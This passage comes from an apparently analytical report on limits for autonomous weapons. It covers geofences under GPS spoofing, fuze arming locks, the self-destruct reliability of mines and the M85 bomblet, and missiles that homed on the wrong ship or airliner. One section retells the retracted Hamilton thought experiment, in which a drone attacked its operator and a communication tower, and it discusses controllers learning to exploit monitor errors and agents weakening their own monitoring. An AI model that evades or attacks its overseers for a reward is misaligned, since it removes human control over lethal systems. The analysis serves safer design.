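The calculation above allows for 50 metres of navigation error. An enemy can cause far more by spoofing, which means broadcasting imitation satellite signals so that a receiver calculates a false position. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones meant to strike Russia hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia, 40 kilometres from the Russian border. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that Ukraine's foreign minister said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them. Ukraine obviously has an interest in blaming Russia, but Höller considers the statement the strongest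 public confirmation so far that Russia uses this tactic. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes one night in November.

Whether or not those drones carried geofences, a fence along the Russian border would have been little use against a false position. A drone 40 kilometres outside its fence does not turn back if its receiver places it inside. The fence can even help the enemy, because if the false position shows the drone about to cross the eastern edge, the monitor will turn it west regardless of what the main controller commands.

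Jamming, which only drowns out the satellite signals, is easier to handle because the receiver can detect that it has lost them. In November, interference forced a Finnair flight to abandon its approach to Kuopio, but it switched runways and landed on time (Katola, 2026, *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*). A drone without satellite signals can estimate its position from its own accelerations. If that estimate drifts by a kilometre an hour, the margin after an hour is 1,060 metres instead of 110. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) adapts barrier functions to vehicles whose state is known only approximately. This helps with ordinary errors, for which a designer can set a maximum, but a spoofer can introduce an error larger than that maximum.

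A geofence can fail without any enemy action if an operator enters the wrong coordinates. For example, an operator might read a latitude of 56 degrees 30 minutes and type 56.30 into a system that expects decimal degrees. The correct entry is 56.50, so the fence moves by a fifth of a degree, or 22 kilometres, and the monitor keeps the drone inside the wrong area. Having two people enter the coordinates separately and comparing the results would catch most errors like this, but not a wrong position in the order they are both reading.

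The monitor also needs an accurate model of the vehicle. In April 2026 the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes the autopilot as new and high-performance. It was not a safety monitor, but a monitor makes the same kind of calculation. If the drone in the geofence example were twice as heavy as its software assumed, its wings could produce only half the sideways acceleration, and its turn would need 90 metres. With 15 metres for delay, that would leave 5 of the 110 metres for navigation error.

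A monitor that shares hardware with the main controller can fail along with it. If they share a processor, a single crash stops both, and if they share a satellite receiver, a false position reading gives both the wrong location. Hobbs and colleagues recommend extra checks, such as watching for a regular signal that each component sends while it is working, and for readings outside a plausible range. They also raise the question of "who checks the checker?", since every added monitor could need another. The usual answer is to keep the monitor simple enough to verify thoroughly. A separate processor and receiver protect the monitor from faults in the guidance software, but it remains a soft limit because it still depends on navigation data.

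Weapons should handle such failures differently from crewed aircraft. Auto GCAS doesn't intervene when a system it relies on has failed, which is sensible with a pilot in the cockpit. A weapon whose monitor did the same would fly on unprotected, so it should abandon its attack instead. Their priorities should differ too when two dangers conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a possible case in which an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence. A system that puts avoiding the ground first may cross the fence, but for an uncrewed weapon near a town, it would usually be better to crash inside the fence.

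### A controller that gains from removing its limits

In all these failures, the weapon's main controller is at worst careless. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who had earlier worked on Auto GCAS, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone that attacked its own operator. According to the society's summary, quoted in Willison (2023), the drone's task was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human making the final decision. Because training had rewarded it for destroying sites, the drone treated the operator's refusals as obstacles and attacked the operator. In the version quoted by Gizmodo Australia, when the drone then lost points for attacking the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

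No such test took place. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The correction, reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, quotes him as saying "We've never run that experiment", though he still thought the outcome plausible. The story is not evidence of how drones behave, but it is useful for asking which limits would hold if a controller scored better without them.

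The points penalty is the weakest safeguard because it covers only the acts somebody thought to penalise. The operator's approval would be an effective safeguard if the drone needed a positive "go" for every attack and couldn't forge one, because destroying the tower would then leave the drone unable to attack anything.

A geofence would hold only if the controller could not change it. On a shared computer, a controller able to write to the monitor's memory could move the boundary. A separate processor prevents that, but the controller could still learn to exploit the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor made a mistake in one situation in a million, a controller that met situations by chance would rarely encounter one. But a controller trained on ten million simulated situations would encounter about ten, and if crossing the fence earned points, training would teach it to seek them out. Hobbs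 and colleagues describe using monitors during training to keep a learning system safe. This also gives the system practice at finding the monitor's mistakes, so a designer should at least make sure that crossing the fence never earns points. A geofence also does not protect the operator and the tower if they are inside it.

Few weapons could act like Hamilton's drone, because neither a fixed homing rule nor a classifier that only labels images can infer that a tower is keeping it from a target. The danger is in learned policies that plan ahead and are trained to maximize a score. Outside the weapons field, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its software agents had weakened their own monitoring.

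Limited fuel would still constrain Hamilton's drone, but the drone could fly farther by slowing to its most efficient speed, so a worst-case test should calculate the reachable area at that speed rather than the planned one. Independent fuze hardware could also constrain the drone, if the guidance software cannot supply the signals that arm the warhead.

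## Arming, self-destruction and self-neutralization

A warhead is kept most of the time in depots, lorries and launch tubes, close to the people who own it. The fuze has to keep it from exploding there, using hardware that the guidance software cannot operate. That protection ends soon after launch. Other mechanisms are meant to stop a weapon from remaining dangerous if it reaches the end of its flight without hitting anything.

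### Two locks on the warhead

The main explosive in a warhead is hard to set off. It needs a shock wave from a detonator, a small, much more sensitive charge. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), a US Navy report, describes the safety and arming device that sits between the two charges. In its basic form, a barrier blocks the path from the detonator to the main explosive, so the warhead stays intact even if the detonator goes off by accident. Arming the weapon means moving the barrier out of the way.

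Locks hold the barrier in place, and each opens only in response to a different physical event. In a typical artillery shell, the jolt of firing forces back a small weight, which frees one lock, and the shell's rapid spin throws the other lock outwards. A shell that falls off a lorry gets a jolt but hardly spins, so the barrier stays in place.

Most First World War fuzes had only one safety mechanism, according to *Proving Fuze Safety*, a presentation by a US Army fuze engineer (Redington, 2024). The rule that a fuze needs two independent "environments", meaning physical conditions such as acceleration or spin, dates from the Second World War. American fuzes must now meet MIL-STD-1316, a standard under which at most one fuze in a million may arm or explode before somebody deliberately starts the arming sequence. After that, the limit on arming is one in 10,000 until the weapon leaves its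 launch tube, and one in 1,000 until it reaches a safe distance from the launcher.

Nobody can test directly for one failure in a million. It would take about three million trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident. Two locks make the problem manageable. If each fails once in 1,000 times, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

and about 3,000 trials of each lock would be enough. Fowler warns that the multiplication is valid only if the locks really are independent, and that two locks in the same housing are not entirely so. If one housing in 10,000 had a crack that released both, the failure rate would be about a hundred times the limit.

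The best record Fowler gives is for a family of Navy devices that arm on the acceleration of a missile launch. Since 1957 the Navy had put more than 175,000 of them into service without a safety failure. If each device counts as one trial, this record shows with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 58,000. The record alone can't establish a rate as low as one in a million, so the rest of the confidence has to come from the design.

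### Where the software stops mattering, and where it starts again

Fuze engineers already use a kind of worst-case test to calculate the chance of an accidental explosion. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that would have to combine to cause one. Redington explains that an engineer can assume that a software-controlled trigger fails every time. If the locks fail at most once in a million, the chance of an explosion is then at most 1 × 1/1,000,000, which still meets the standard. Engineers can therefore establish that the warhead is safe in its depot without reading the trigger's code.

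The standard requires this separation. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012), a preview of the current edition, lists a requirement to isolate control of the safety features from the munition's other processes. The fuze must also be unable to arm until it has sensed the physical conditions of a launch. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) describes a design that breaks the rules, in which the missile's guidance processor sends the fuze a measurement of 10 g of acceleration lasting eight seconds. One possible objection in the quiz is that the fuze does not sense the acceleration itself. With such a design, faulty guidance software could help arm the warhead by sending a false report, which would have no effect on a weight and a spring that sense the acceleration directly.

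The fuze is the part of a weapon that comes closest to a limit independent of the objective. A learned policy can steer, wait and send any signal its connections allow, but it can't give a missile in a crate the launch acceleration its fuze needs to arm. A geofence monitor, by contrast, needs a correct position and a correct model of the aircraft.

Some newer fuzes are less clear-cut because they have no barrier. They use only insensitive explosives, which take a pulse of more than 500 volts to set off, and switches keep the firing capacitor uncharged until launch. Janow lists a requirement for at least three switches. At least one must be dynamic, meaning it passes energy only while a circuit keeps switching it on and off, so it can't arm the weapon by jamming in one position. This is sound engineering, but logic chips operate the switches, and their separation from the guidance software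 depends on how the designers lay out the electronics.

This kind of limit offers less protection in a small, cheap drone than in a missile. Fowler points out that a device armed by acceleration is useless in a munition that never accelerates at more than one g. A quadcopter's fuze could respond to airspeed or height instead, but the guidance software can produce both by flying the drone. Fowler advises designers to avoid arming signals that result from the weapon's own actions. A pin that the crew pulls before take-off would follow that advice, but it gives no protection once removed.

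For every weapon, the protection is mainly for the side that launches it. *MIL-STD-1316E*, an older edition of the standard, counts safety failures only until the weapon is far enough away or friendly forces no longer need protection. Fowler notes that the standard normally doesn't cover the part of a weapon that detects the target. Once the weapon is armed, the fuze works as well against a bus as against a tank. If a missile arms 500 metres from its launcher and flies 50 kilometres, the fuze keeps the warhead safe for the first 1 per cent of the flight.

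Even the launching crew can lose the protection of a minimum arming distance if the weapon turns back, as USS Tang's torpedo did, because arming depends on how far the weapon has run rather than how far it is from the crew.

A designer could protect more people by delaying the arming. If a clock inside the fuze kept the warhead unarmed for the first 45 kilometres of a 50-kilometre flight, a missile that came down early would fall without its warhead detonating. The guidance software could not shorten the delay. But the crew could no longer attack nearby targets, and a missile with a bad policy could still circle over a town until the warhead armed.

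### Making a missed weapon harmless

International law has required some weapons to disable themselves for more than a century. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids the use of torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target. It also requires an unanchored sea mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, and an anchored mine to do so as soon as it breaks loose. These rules were meant to protect peaceful shipping from drifting weapons.

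The convention does not specify how a torpedo should become harmless or how quickly. Designers usually made it sink at the end of its run. This works well for a torpedo that runs straight, but one that homes on noise can miss a ship, turn and search again. It remains just as dangerous to every other ship within reach until its battery runs out.

The rule was also legally weak, because the convention applied only if every country in a war had joined it. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, although it has influenced customary law.

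Modern treaty language distinguishes three ways for a munition to become harmless by itself. The definitions are in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), the landmine protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons:

- **Self-destruction** is the work of an automatic mechanism, built in or attached, that destroys the munition.
- **Self-neutralization** is the work of a built-in automatic mechanism that makes the munition inoperable without destroying it, for example by moving a barrier back in front of the detonator.
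- **Self-deactivation** happens when a component that the munition needs, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted.

A self-destruct mechanism needs a working clock and detonator, and if either fails, the munition may stay live. Self-neutralization also needs a part to move or switch at the right time. Self-deactivation needs only the battery to run down, which eventually happens to every battery, though cold or a circuit fault can delay it.

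Only self-destruction gets rid of the explosive. A farmer can't tell a mine with a dead battery from a live one, and a clearance team has to treat it as live. The same is true of a dud whose fuze never armed. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and unexploded bombs, describes a test of unarmed M85 bomblets, a type used in Lebanon. Testers put them into a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling, and 19.4 per cent exploded.

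Arming, self-destruction and self-neutralization mechanisms can all be hard limits if the guidance software cannot affect them. Unlike recall by radio, they need no communications link. Hard limits can still be unreliable, because the term refers only to what controls them. A purely mechanical self-destruct device can fail one time in four, and changing the weapon's objective would not affect that rate.

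### The landmine protocol's arithmetic

Under the protocol, at most 10 per cent of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, and with both mechanisms, at most one in 1,000 activated mines may still work as a mine after 120 days. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same limits unless they are in a marked, guarded and fenced area.

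The chance that a mine still works after 120 days is

P(self-destruction fails) × P(the backup fails, given that self-destruction failed)

If 10 per cent of the mines fail to self-destruct, the most allowed, the backup has to disable at least 99 per cent of them, because its failure rate can be at most 0.001/0.1, or 1 per cent. Of 100,000 mines, up to 10,000 could remain after 30 days and up to 100 could still work after 120 days.

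The backup's failure rate has to be measured on mines that have already failed to self-destruct, which are not typical. Suppose a fault that stops the self-destruct clock also stops the circuit that drains the battery. If 2 per cent of the mines that fail to self-destruct have this fault and can still detect a footstep, about 200 of the 100,000 stay live, twice the limit. Some shared faults are helpful, though, such as a battery that dies early and prevents the mine from firing as well as from self-destructing.

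These limits would greatly reduce the danger from mines if mines met them. 100,000 ordinary mines that stay live for ten years amount to 365 million mine-days of danger. If instead all of them stay live for 30 days, 10,000 for another 90 days and 100 for the rest of the ten years, the total is about 4.3 million, a reduction of nearly 99 per cent. But a live mine still cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and about 70 per cent of the remaining danger falls in the first month, before the mechanisms have acted.

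The protocol sets no numerical limits for scattered anti-vehicle mines. It requires both an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a self-deactivating backup, but only "to the extent feasible".

### American mines in Kuwait

American forces used 117,634 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. The Department of Defense said that 0.01 per cent of such mines fail to self-destruct, so about 12 should have been left. A contractor that cleared one of Kuwait's seven battlefield sectors reported finding 1,977 of them.

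The contractor's count is 1.7 per cent of all the mines used, and the true figure would be higher if any remained in the other sectors or in Iraq. Over 14 years, testers had laid almost 67,000 of these mines at a proving ground and found none live afterwards. But the count is not surprising given the Army's field manual, which put the share that fail to self-destruct as intended at 2 to 5 per cent. That would be between about 2,350 and 5,900 of the mines used in the war.

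The Department of Defense objected that the contractor had confused different kinds of ordnance. The contractor had reported 746 duds of one type of anti-tank mine, although American forces had fired only 432. GAO could not resolve the discrepancy, but replied that the Department had offered no better data and that one of the Department's own project managers had visited the clearance work and found the records thorough. Without those 746, the contractor's count is still 1,231 duds, about a hundred times the expected number. The contractor may have misidentified other mines too, or the forces may have used many more than they recorded.

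The result is less damning when judged against the protocol, which came five years later. The 1.7 per cent failure rate is well within the 10 per cent limit. The limit of one working mine in 1,000 after 120 days would have allowed about 118, but the count of duds does not show how many could still work. Former employees of the contractor told GAO that they had experienced what they thought were self-destructing mines exploding for no apparent reason more than a year after the war. They suspected the desert heat. If they were right, those mines were still dangerous after their batteries had run down.

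### M85 bomblets in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli bomblet weighing about 300 grams, and a single artillery shell scatters 49 of them. It should explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a slow-burning fuse should set it off a few seconds later. States and manufacturers regarded it as the most reliable design of its kind, with a failure rate below 1 per cent. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), written by a bomb-disposal expert, a Norwegian defence scientist and a policy adviser, compares that claim with what was left behind after Israel used the bomblet in 2006.

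Clearance teams searched strike sites in southern Lebanon, above and below the surface. They used the empty shells to work out how many bomblets had fallen.

| Site | Duds found | Bomblets delivered | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | at least 19 | at most 196 | 9.7% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 17 | 147 | 11.6% |
| Bafliyah | 6 | 49 | 12.2% |
| Together | 42 | 392 | 10.7% |

In Norwegian tests the year before the study, 104 of 9,408 M85s failed, or 1.1 per cent. The failure rate in the field was about ten times higher.

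The Lebanese sample is small and comes from places where people had already reported duds, so it may overstate the average. But King and colleagues also made choices that lowered the figure. At Bafliyah they left out three shells that had opened too low or not at all, which had produced 43 duds from 147 bomblets. The study doesn't claim to give an average for the whole war, but a true rate of 1 per cent is very hard to reconcile with rates of around 10 per cent at three sites.

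The self-destruct mechanism made little difference even in the tests, lowering the overall failure rate from 1.4 per cent to 1.1. It can work only if the bomblet has armed, and 95 of the 104 duds had not armed properly. Some had damaged their fuzes by scraping against their neighbours as they left the shell. The mechanism also uses the same detonator as the impact fuze, so a bad detonator disables both. Of the 35 bomblets that armed and then failed on impact, the mechanism destroyed 26, or 74 per cent. With so few cases, the true success rate could be from about 58 to 86 per cent.

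In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that opened normally had fully armed. This suggests that roughly one bomblet in 20 had failed on impact and then failed to self-destruct, compared with about one in 1,000 in the tests. Part of the reason may be that the test range is hard, flat gravel, where the impact fuze is more likely to work and the self-destruct backup is rarely needed.

Manufacturers sometimes quoted a much lower "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent for the M85. King and colleagues argue that other duds are hazardous too, because an unarmed bomblet can finish arming when somebody handles it. The explosions in the concrete mixer support this argument.

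### Technical limits in place of a ban

Diplomats learned of these results while negotiating the Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008. Some states wanted to exempt any bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism, or any with a failure rate below 1 per cent. According to Norwegian People's Aid, the final treaty exempted neither. Borrie (2009) reports in *Unacceptable Harm* that France withdrew its Ogre shell, which held 63 self-destructing bomblets, in connection with signing the treaty.

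Article 2(2)(c) does contain a much narrower exemption. A munition does not count as a cluster munition if it contains fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, releases two submunitions, which descend by parachute and scan the ground with radar and infrared sensors. A submunition that detects something matching a vehicle fires a metal slug at it. No person approves the shot, so these are autonomous weapons as defined here. The exemption requires each submunition to find its own target, because a weapon that attacks one vehicle does less harm to everyone around it than one that scatters explosives over a whole field.

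The cap on the number of submunitions does more to limit duds than self-destruction does. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) compares 500 missiles that each carry one warhead with 500 that each carry 950 bomblets. At a 10 per cent failure rate, the first group leaves 50 duds and the second leaves 47,500. The same calculation works for munitions that carry numbers in between.

| Munition | Explosive charges in each | Duds from 500 munitions at 10% failure |
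|---|---|---|
| Missile with a single warhead | 1 | 50 |
| The most the exemption allows | 9 | 450 |
| Shell with M85s | 49 | 2,450 |
| Missile with bomblets | 950 | 47,500 |

Anyone can count and weigh submunitions, whereas a failure rate depends on the ground, the weather and the age of the fuzes. This is the best argument for using the exemption as a model for autonomous weapons. States accepted technical limits in place of a complete ban, and the most important of those limits still work when the mechanisms fail. The exemption also shows that such limits can have support well beyond the weapons' manufacturers. Norwegian People's Aid, which opposes cluster munitions, lists submunitions of this kind, known generally as sensor-fuzed weapons, among the alternatives states should buy.

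The exemption is a weaker safeguard against attacks on the wrong target. It sets no standard for recognition, so a submunition that mistakes buses for armoured vehicles could meet every condition. In the worst-case test, the cap limits one munition to nine wrong targets, but nothing limits how many munitions an army fires. The treaty also requires the two self-acting mechanisms but sets no minimum reliability for them. King and colleagues note that measuring the reliability of sensor-fuzed weapons through live firings would be prohibitively expensive.

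An exemption can also encourage requests for further exemptions. Lithuania has since withdrawn from the convention. Norwegian People's Aid disputes recent claims that improved self-destruct mechanisms now "minimize humanitarian concerns". It argues that no new cluster munition changes the lesson of the M85, and that even a 1 per cent failure rate in Lebanon would still have left about 40,000 duds.

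In 1996 the United States wanted to keep using self-destructing mines anywhere until an international ban took effect, according to Human Rights Watch. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty made no exception for these mines, and the United States did not join. The precedents on self-destruction are therefore mixed, but the draft text on autonomous weapons addresses it again.

### CBU-105 bombs in Yemen

The American CBU-105 resembles the weapons allowed by the exemption, but it carries too many submunitions (40) to qualify. The bomb releases ten canisters, each of which throws out four spinning discs that use infrared and laser sensors to search for vehicles. A disc that finds no target is designed to destroy itself in the air, and one that reaches the ground intact is designed to become inoperable soon afterwards. The manufacturer said that less than 1 per cent of the submunitions were left unexploded,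 which was also the American limit for exports.

The Saudi-led coalition used the bomb in Yemen from 2015. Human rights investigators photographed canisters on the ground with discs still attached. These canisters had failed before the sensors or the self-destruct mechanism could operate, much like the M85 shells that never opened. Each canister holds 10 per cent of a bomb's submunitions, so if one fails, nine other bombs would have to work perfectly to bring the average failure rate down to 1 per cent.

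The photographs prove that the mechanisms can fail in combat. They don't provide a reliable failure rate, because the coalition did not publish how many bombs it dropped, and investigators went to places where something had gone wrong.

### The missile that fell on Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from the border, and killed two people. Polish and NATO leaders soon concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian S-300 air defence missile that had missed its target. President Zelenskyy at first denied that it was Ukrainian.

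An S-300 missile should destroy itself in the air after a miss, and this one evidently did not do so in time. This single accident does not give a failure rate, because we don't know how many times the mechanism worked. Ukraine had fired a great many interceptors by then, so the mechanism may still work nearly every time. But anyone who launches thousands of missiles near a border should expect even a rare failure to happen eventually.

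Successful self-destruction would not necessarily have been safe either. An S-300 missile weighs well over a tonne, and if it is destroyed in the air, its fragments still fall to the ground. This is clearly better than letting the warhead reach the ground if the missile is over fields, but over a city it spreads the danger across many streets, and a piece of casing weighing a few kilograms can kill. Small munitions have the same problem on a smaller scale. An M85's fragments are likely to be lethal within 10 to 12 metres, whether it explodes on impact or self-destructs beside someone who has come to help the wounded.

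Self-neutralization prevents the explosion, but the missile still falls. One tonne of metal moving at 200 metres per second carries about 20 million joules, the energy of roughly five kilograms of TNT. A warhead of more than 100 kilograms would release far more energy, but the impact could still destroy a house.

The choice between self-destruction and self-neutralization matters more when the weapon's objective is bad. A self-destruct timer fixes when a loitering munition explodes, but the guidance software determines where it is at that moment. A policy with the objective of harming a crowd could keep the munition circling overhead until the timer detonated the warhead, even if separate hardware prevented it from attacking anything. If the timer made the warhead inoperable instead, waiting would cause no harm beyond the impact of the falling aircraft.

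## Homing missiles that struck the wrong ship or aircraft

The missile that fell on Przewodów seems to have hit the village by chance. In the four cases below, a crew chose a target and the missile then steered itself into something else: a container ship in 1982, a freighter in 1988, an airliner in 2001 and a naval support ship in 2020. The cases can be compared by what limits were in force, whether those limits held, whether the homing rule worked as designed, and whether tighter limits would have prevented the loss without an unacceptable loss of military effectiveness.

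These cases can show how such failures happen but not how often, because nobody publishes how many similar launches ended well. Other cases, such as the allied aircraft that American Patriot missiles shot down in 2003, would show other causes. Official investigators reported on the container ship and the airliner, but most public information about the other two cases comes from military statements and news reports in the first few days.

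### The Atlantic Conveyor, 1982

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, the pilots of two Argentine jets set out to sink a British aircraft carrier with Exocet anti-ship missiles. The missiles instead hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that Britain had requisitioned to carry aircraft and stores. Twelve of the 149 people on board died, according to the military history site Think Defence. *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* (Brooks, 2022) is the fullest reconstruction. Brooks had served as an officer on the ship, and he drew on the Board of Inquiry's report, ships' logs and witnesses from both warships involved.

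The Exocet had fairly tight limits for its time. According to *The Exocet Threat*, the missile flew towards coordinates from the launching aircraft with its radar seeker off, so that nothing could divert it on the way. About five miles out, the seeker came on and searched only the area the target could have reached by then. French technicians had reportedly helped the Argentines set the missiles to search mainly for carrier-sized ships.

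The pilots climbed briefly to use their own radar and saw one small ship with two large ones behind it. Brooks concludes that these were the frigate HMS Ambuscade, the carrier HMS Hermes and the Atlantic Conveyor, and that the pilots chose Hermes as the largest. They launched from about 30 miles away and turned for home. At ten miles a minute, the missiles would arrive in three minutes.

Ambuscade and Hermes fired chaff, clouds of thin reflective strips that look like a ship on radar. Hermes also turned her bow towards the missiles to give a smaller echo. The Atlantic Conveyor had no chaff and was supposed to turn her stern towards them, but Hermes ordered her onto a course that exposed her side. The missiles' seekers probably locked onto the chaff, lost it as they flew through, and searched again. The missiles then turned towards the Atlantic Conveyor, which was almost side-on and gave a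 larger echo than Hermes.

As far as anyone can tell, the missiles stayed within every limit and their homing rule worked as designed. A shorter range would not have saved the Atlantic Conveyor, because she was about a mile from Hermes when the missiles struck, and a missile with enough fuel to reach one ship could reach the other. A narrower search would probably not have saved her either. A carrier at 25 knots moves more than a mile in three minutes, so a search area large enough to be certain to contain Hermes would very likely have contained the Atlantic Conveyor too.

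The official accounts conflict. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, thought the pilots had probably fired at Ambuscade, and wrote that the Atlantic Conveyor's captain had ordered the turn to protect his ship. The Board of Inquiry found that the order came from Hermes. The Ministry of Defence's *Falklands* is a report that Hermes sent the same evening. Its catalogue entry describes two Exocets fired at Hermes, which supports Brooks on the choice of target. The Board counted two hits, but *F47 HMS Coventry MV Atlantic Conveyor sunk* reports that one missile hit the ship and that little is known of the other.

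The ship was ordered to turn to port onto 040°. Brooks suspects the intended order was to turn 40 degrees to port, which would have taken her from 170° to 130° and put her stern to the missiles. This would explain the figure in the order, but no record confirms it. A line in Woodward's war diary, "Using merchant vessels as spare targets probably not such a good idea", raises the possibility that she was deliberately turned into danger, but he told Brooks he would never have authorised that.

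Although the Argentine pilots had meant to hit a different ship, the Atlantic Conveyor was probably a lawful target. She was carrying cluster bombs, and a ministerial answer in Hansard (1982) lists three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters among the losses. The commander of the British land forces considered her destruction the most serious loss of the war. None of this affected how the missiles homed, since a neutral container ship in the same place would have given much the same radar echo.

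### Searching again after losing the target

The Atlantic Conveyor would probably have survived if the Exocets had been designed to destroy themselves on losing their first lock, because they would have exploded in or near the chaff. But the ability to search again is part of what makes the missile useful. Without it, any ship with a few rounds of chaff could have defeated any Exocet, and nobody would have bought the missile.

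A missile's second search is more dangerous than its first. At launch, the crew has good reason to think that the target is in the search area. But if the missile has followed a decoy or missed, or another missile has hit the target, the target may no longer be there. In that case, any ship or aircraft the missile attacks will be the wrong one.

The extra danger depends on the leftover fuel. If the seeker accepts any large ship and the missile can still fly a distance L, the false-attack model, with λ now counting other large ships, puts the chance that it finds a wrong one at

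P = 1 − exp(−λ × w × L)

Suppose a missile with a range of 70 kilometres loses its target after 50. If its seeker covers a strip ten kilometres wide and there is one other large ship per 500 square kilometres, it has a 33 per cent chance of finding one in the remaining 20 kilometres. If the target had been 20 kilometres away, the missile would have 50 kilometres left and the chance would be 63 per cent. Firing at the nearer target therefore poses a greater risk to ships beyond it, because the missile has more fuel left if it misses.

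A designer could allow a short second search. A ship at 25 knots moves only about 400 metres in 30 seconds, so if the original target is still afloat, it is close to where the seeker lost it. A missile that searched for two more kilometres and then made itself harmless would keep much of its chance of finding the right ship, but its chance of finding a wrong one would fall to about 4 per cent. The original target could still escape if it has moved to one side or the missile has already passed it.

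This would not have protected the Atlantic Conveyor, which was too close to Hermes. Five days later, on 30 May, Exocets launched at the carrier group "were evaded and exploded harmlessly", according to the official despatch in The London Gazette (1982). (The despatch refers to a number of missiles, although by Brooks's count Argentina had only one air-launched Exocet left.) An Exocet that misses its intended target can therefore hurt no one or kill twelve people, depending on what else is nearby.

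### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, 2001

Flight 1812 is the clearest case of a missile's leftover range becoming a danger. On 4 October 2001, Ukrainian forces were firing at target drones from the Crimean coast in a joint exercise with Russia. One of their weapons was the S-200, a large anti-aircraft missile with a range of roughly 250 kilometres. A ground radar illuminates the target, and the missile steers towards the reflected signal.

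According to *Sibir Airlines Tupolev TU-154M plane is shot down*, another missile had already destroyed the drone, and the S-200 flew on instead of destroying itself. A Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 78 people over the Black Sea from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk. In their final statement, which the Aviation Safety Network reproduces, the investigators said that the missile's warhead struck the aircraft at 11,100 metres on an international flight path. The cabin lost pressure and caught fire, and the aircraft fell into the sea, killing everyone on board.

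The homing rule probably worked as designed. A radar beam continues past a drone, so an airliner farther along the beam reflects it too. Once the drone was gone, the airliner may have produced the best remaining reflection.

It is less clear why the missile did not self-destruct. The mechanism may have broken. It may also have been working but never triggered, if it was designed to act when the missile lost its signal and the seeker passed straight from the drone's reflection to the airliner's. A timer that starts at launch avoids this problem because it works whether or not the seeker is tracking anything.

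Such a timer would almost certainly have saved the aircraft. If the drone was 60 kilometres away and the missile averaged one kilometre a second, a 90-second timer would have ended the flight about 90 kilometres out, more than 100 kilometres short of the airliner. A permanent 90-second limit would make the S-200 useless at long range, which is its purpose, but the crew could set the timer for each launch using the target's distance on radar. With 90 seconds, the missile could still hit a bomber fleeing at 250 metres per second from 60 kilometres away, which it would catch after 80 seconds.

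The crew also had a form of recall, since switching off the ground radar would have left the missile with nothing to steer by. On the same rough figures, the missile took more than two minutes to fly from the drone's position to the airliner. The crew had time to press a switch, but perhaps not to realise that a missile everyone expected to destroy itself was homing on an aircraft over 200 kilometres away.

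Ukraine never fully accepted the findings, and its forces initially denied responsibility. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the president confirmed ten days after the crash that a missile from the exercise had brought the aircraft down, but Wikipedia's *Siberia Airlines Flight 1812* says Ukraine eventually admitted only that it "might have" caused the crash. The government paid $15.6 million to the victims' relatives, Kyiv Post reported. FlightGlobal reported that Ukraine flew another Tu-154 along the same route that November and ran a computer test of how the strike could have happened. Ukraine's doubts do not seem strong, because the investigators specifically identified the missile, its warhead and its launch position.

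### The Jag Vivek, 1988

In December 1988, an F/A-18 from the carrier USS Constellation fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile at a hulk in a missile range off Hawaii. The missile instead hit the Jag Vivek, an Indian freighter, and killed one of its crew. According to a US Navy statement quoted in Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1* (1988), the aircraft's crew had fired the missile close enough to the freighter's path "for the missile's seeker to guide on it instead of the original target".

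One of the two main limits the exercise depended on was an empty sea. The Navy had announced four days earlier that it would be using the range, and it broadcast warnings by radio. *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) quotes a spokesman who said that searching the area for ships before firing was standard practice, and that he would find it "difficult to believe" that nobody had done so. The freighter was still in the area, and the pilot could not see that there were two ships because he launched from beyond visual range of both.

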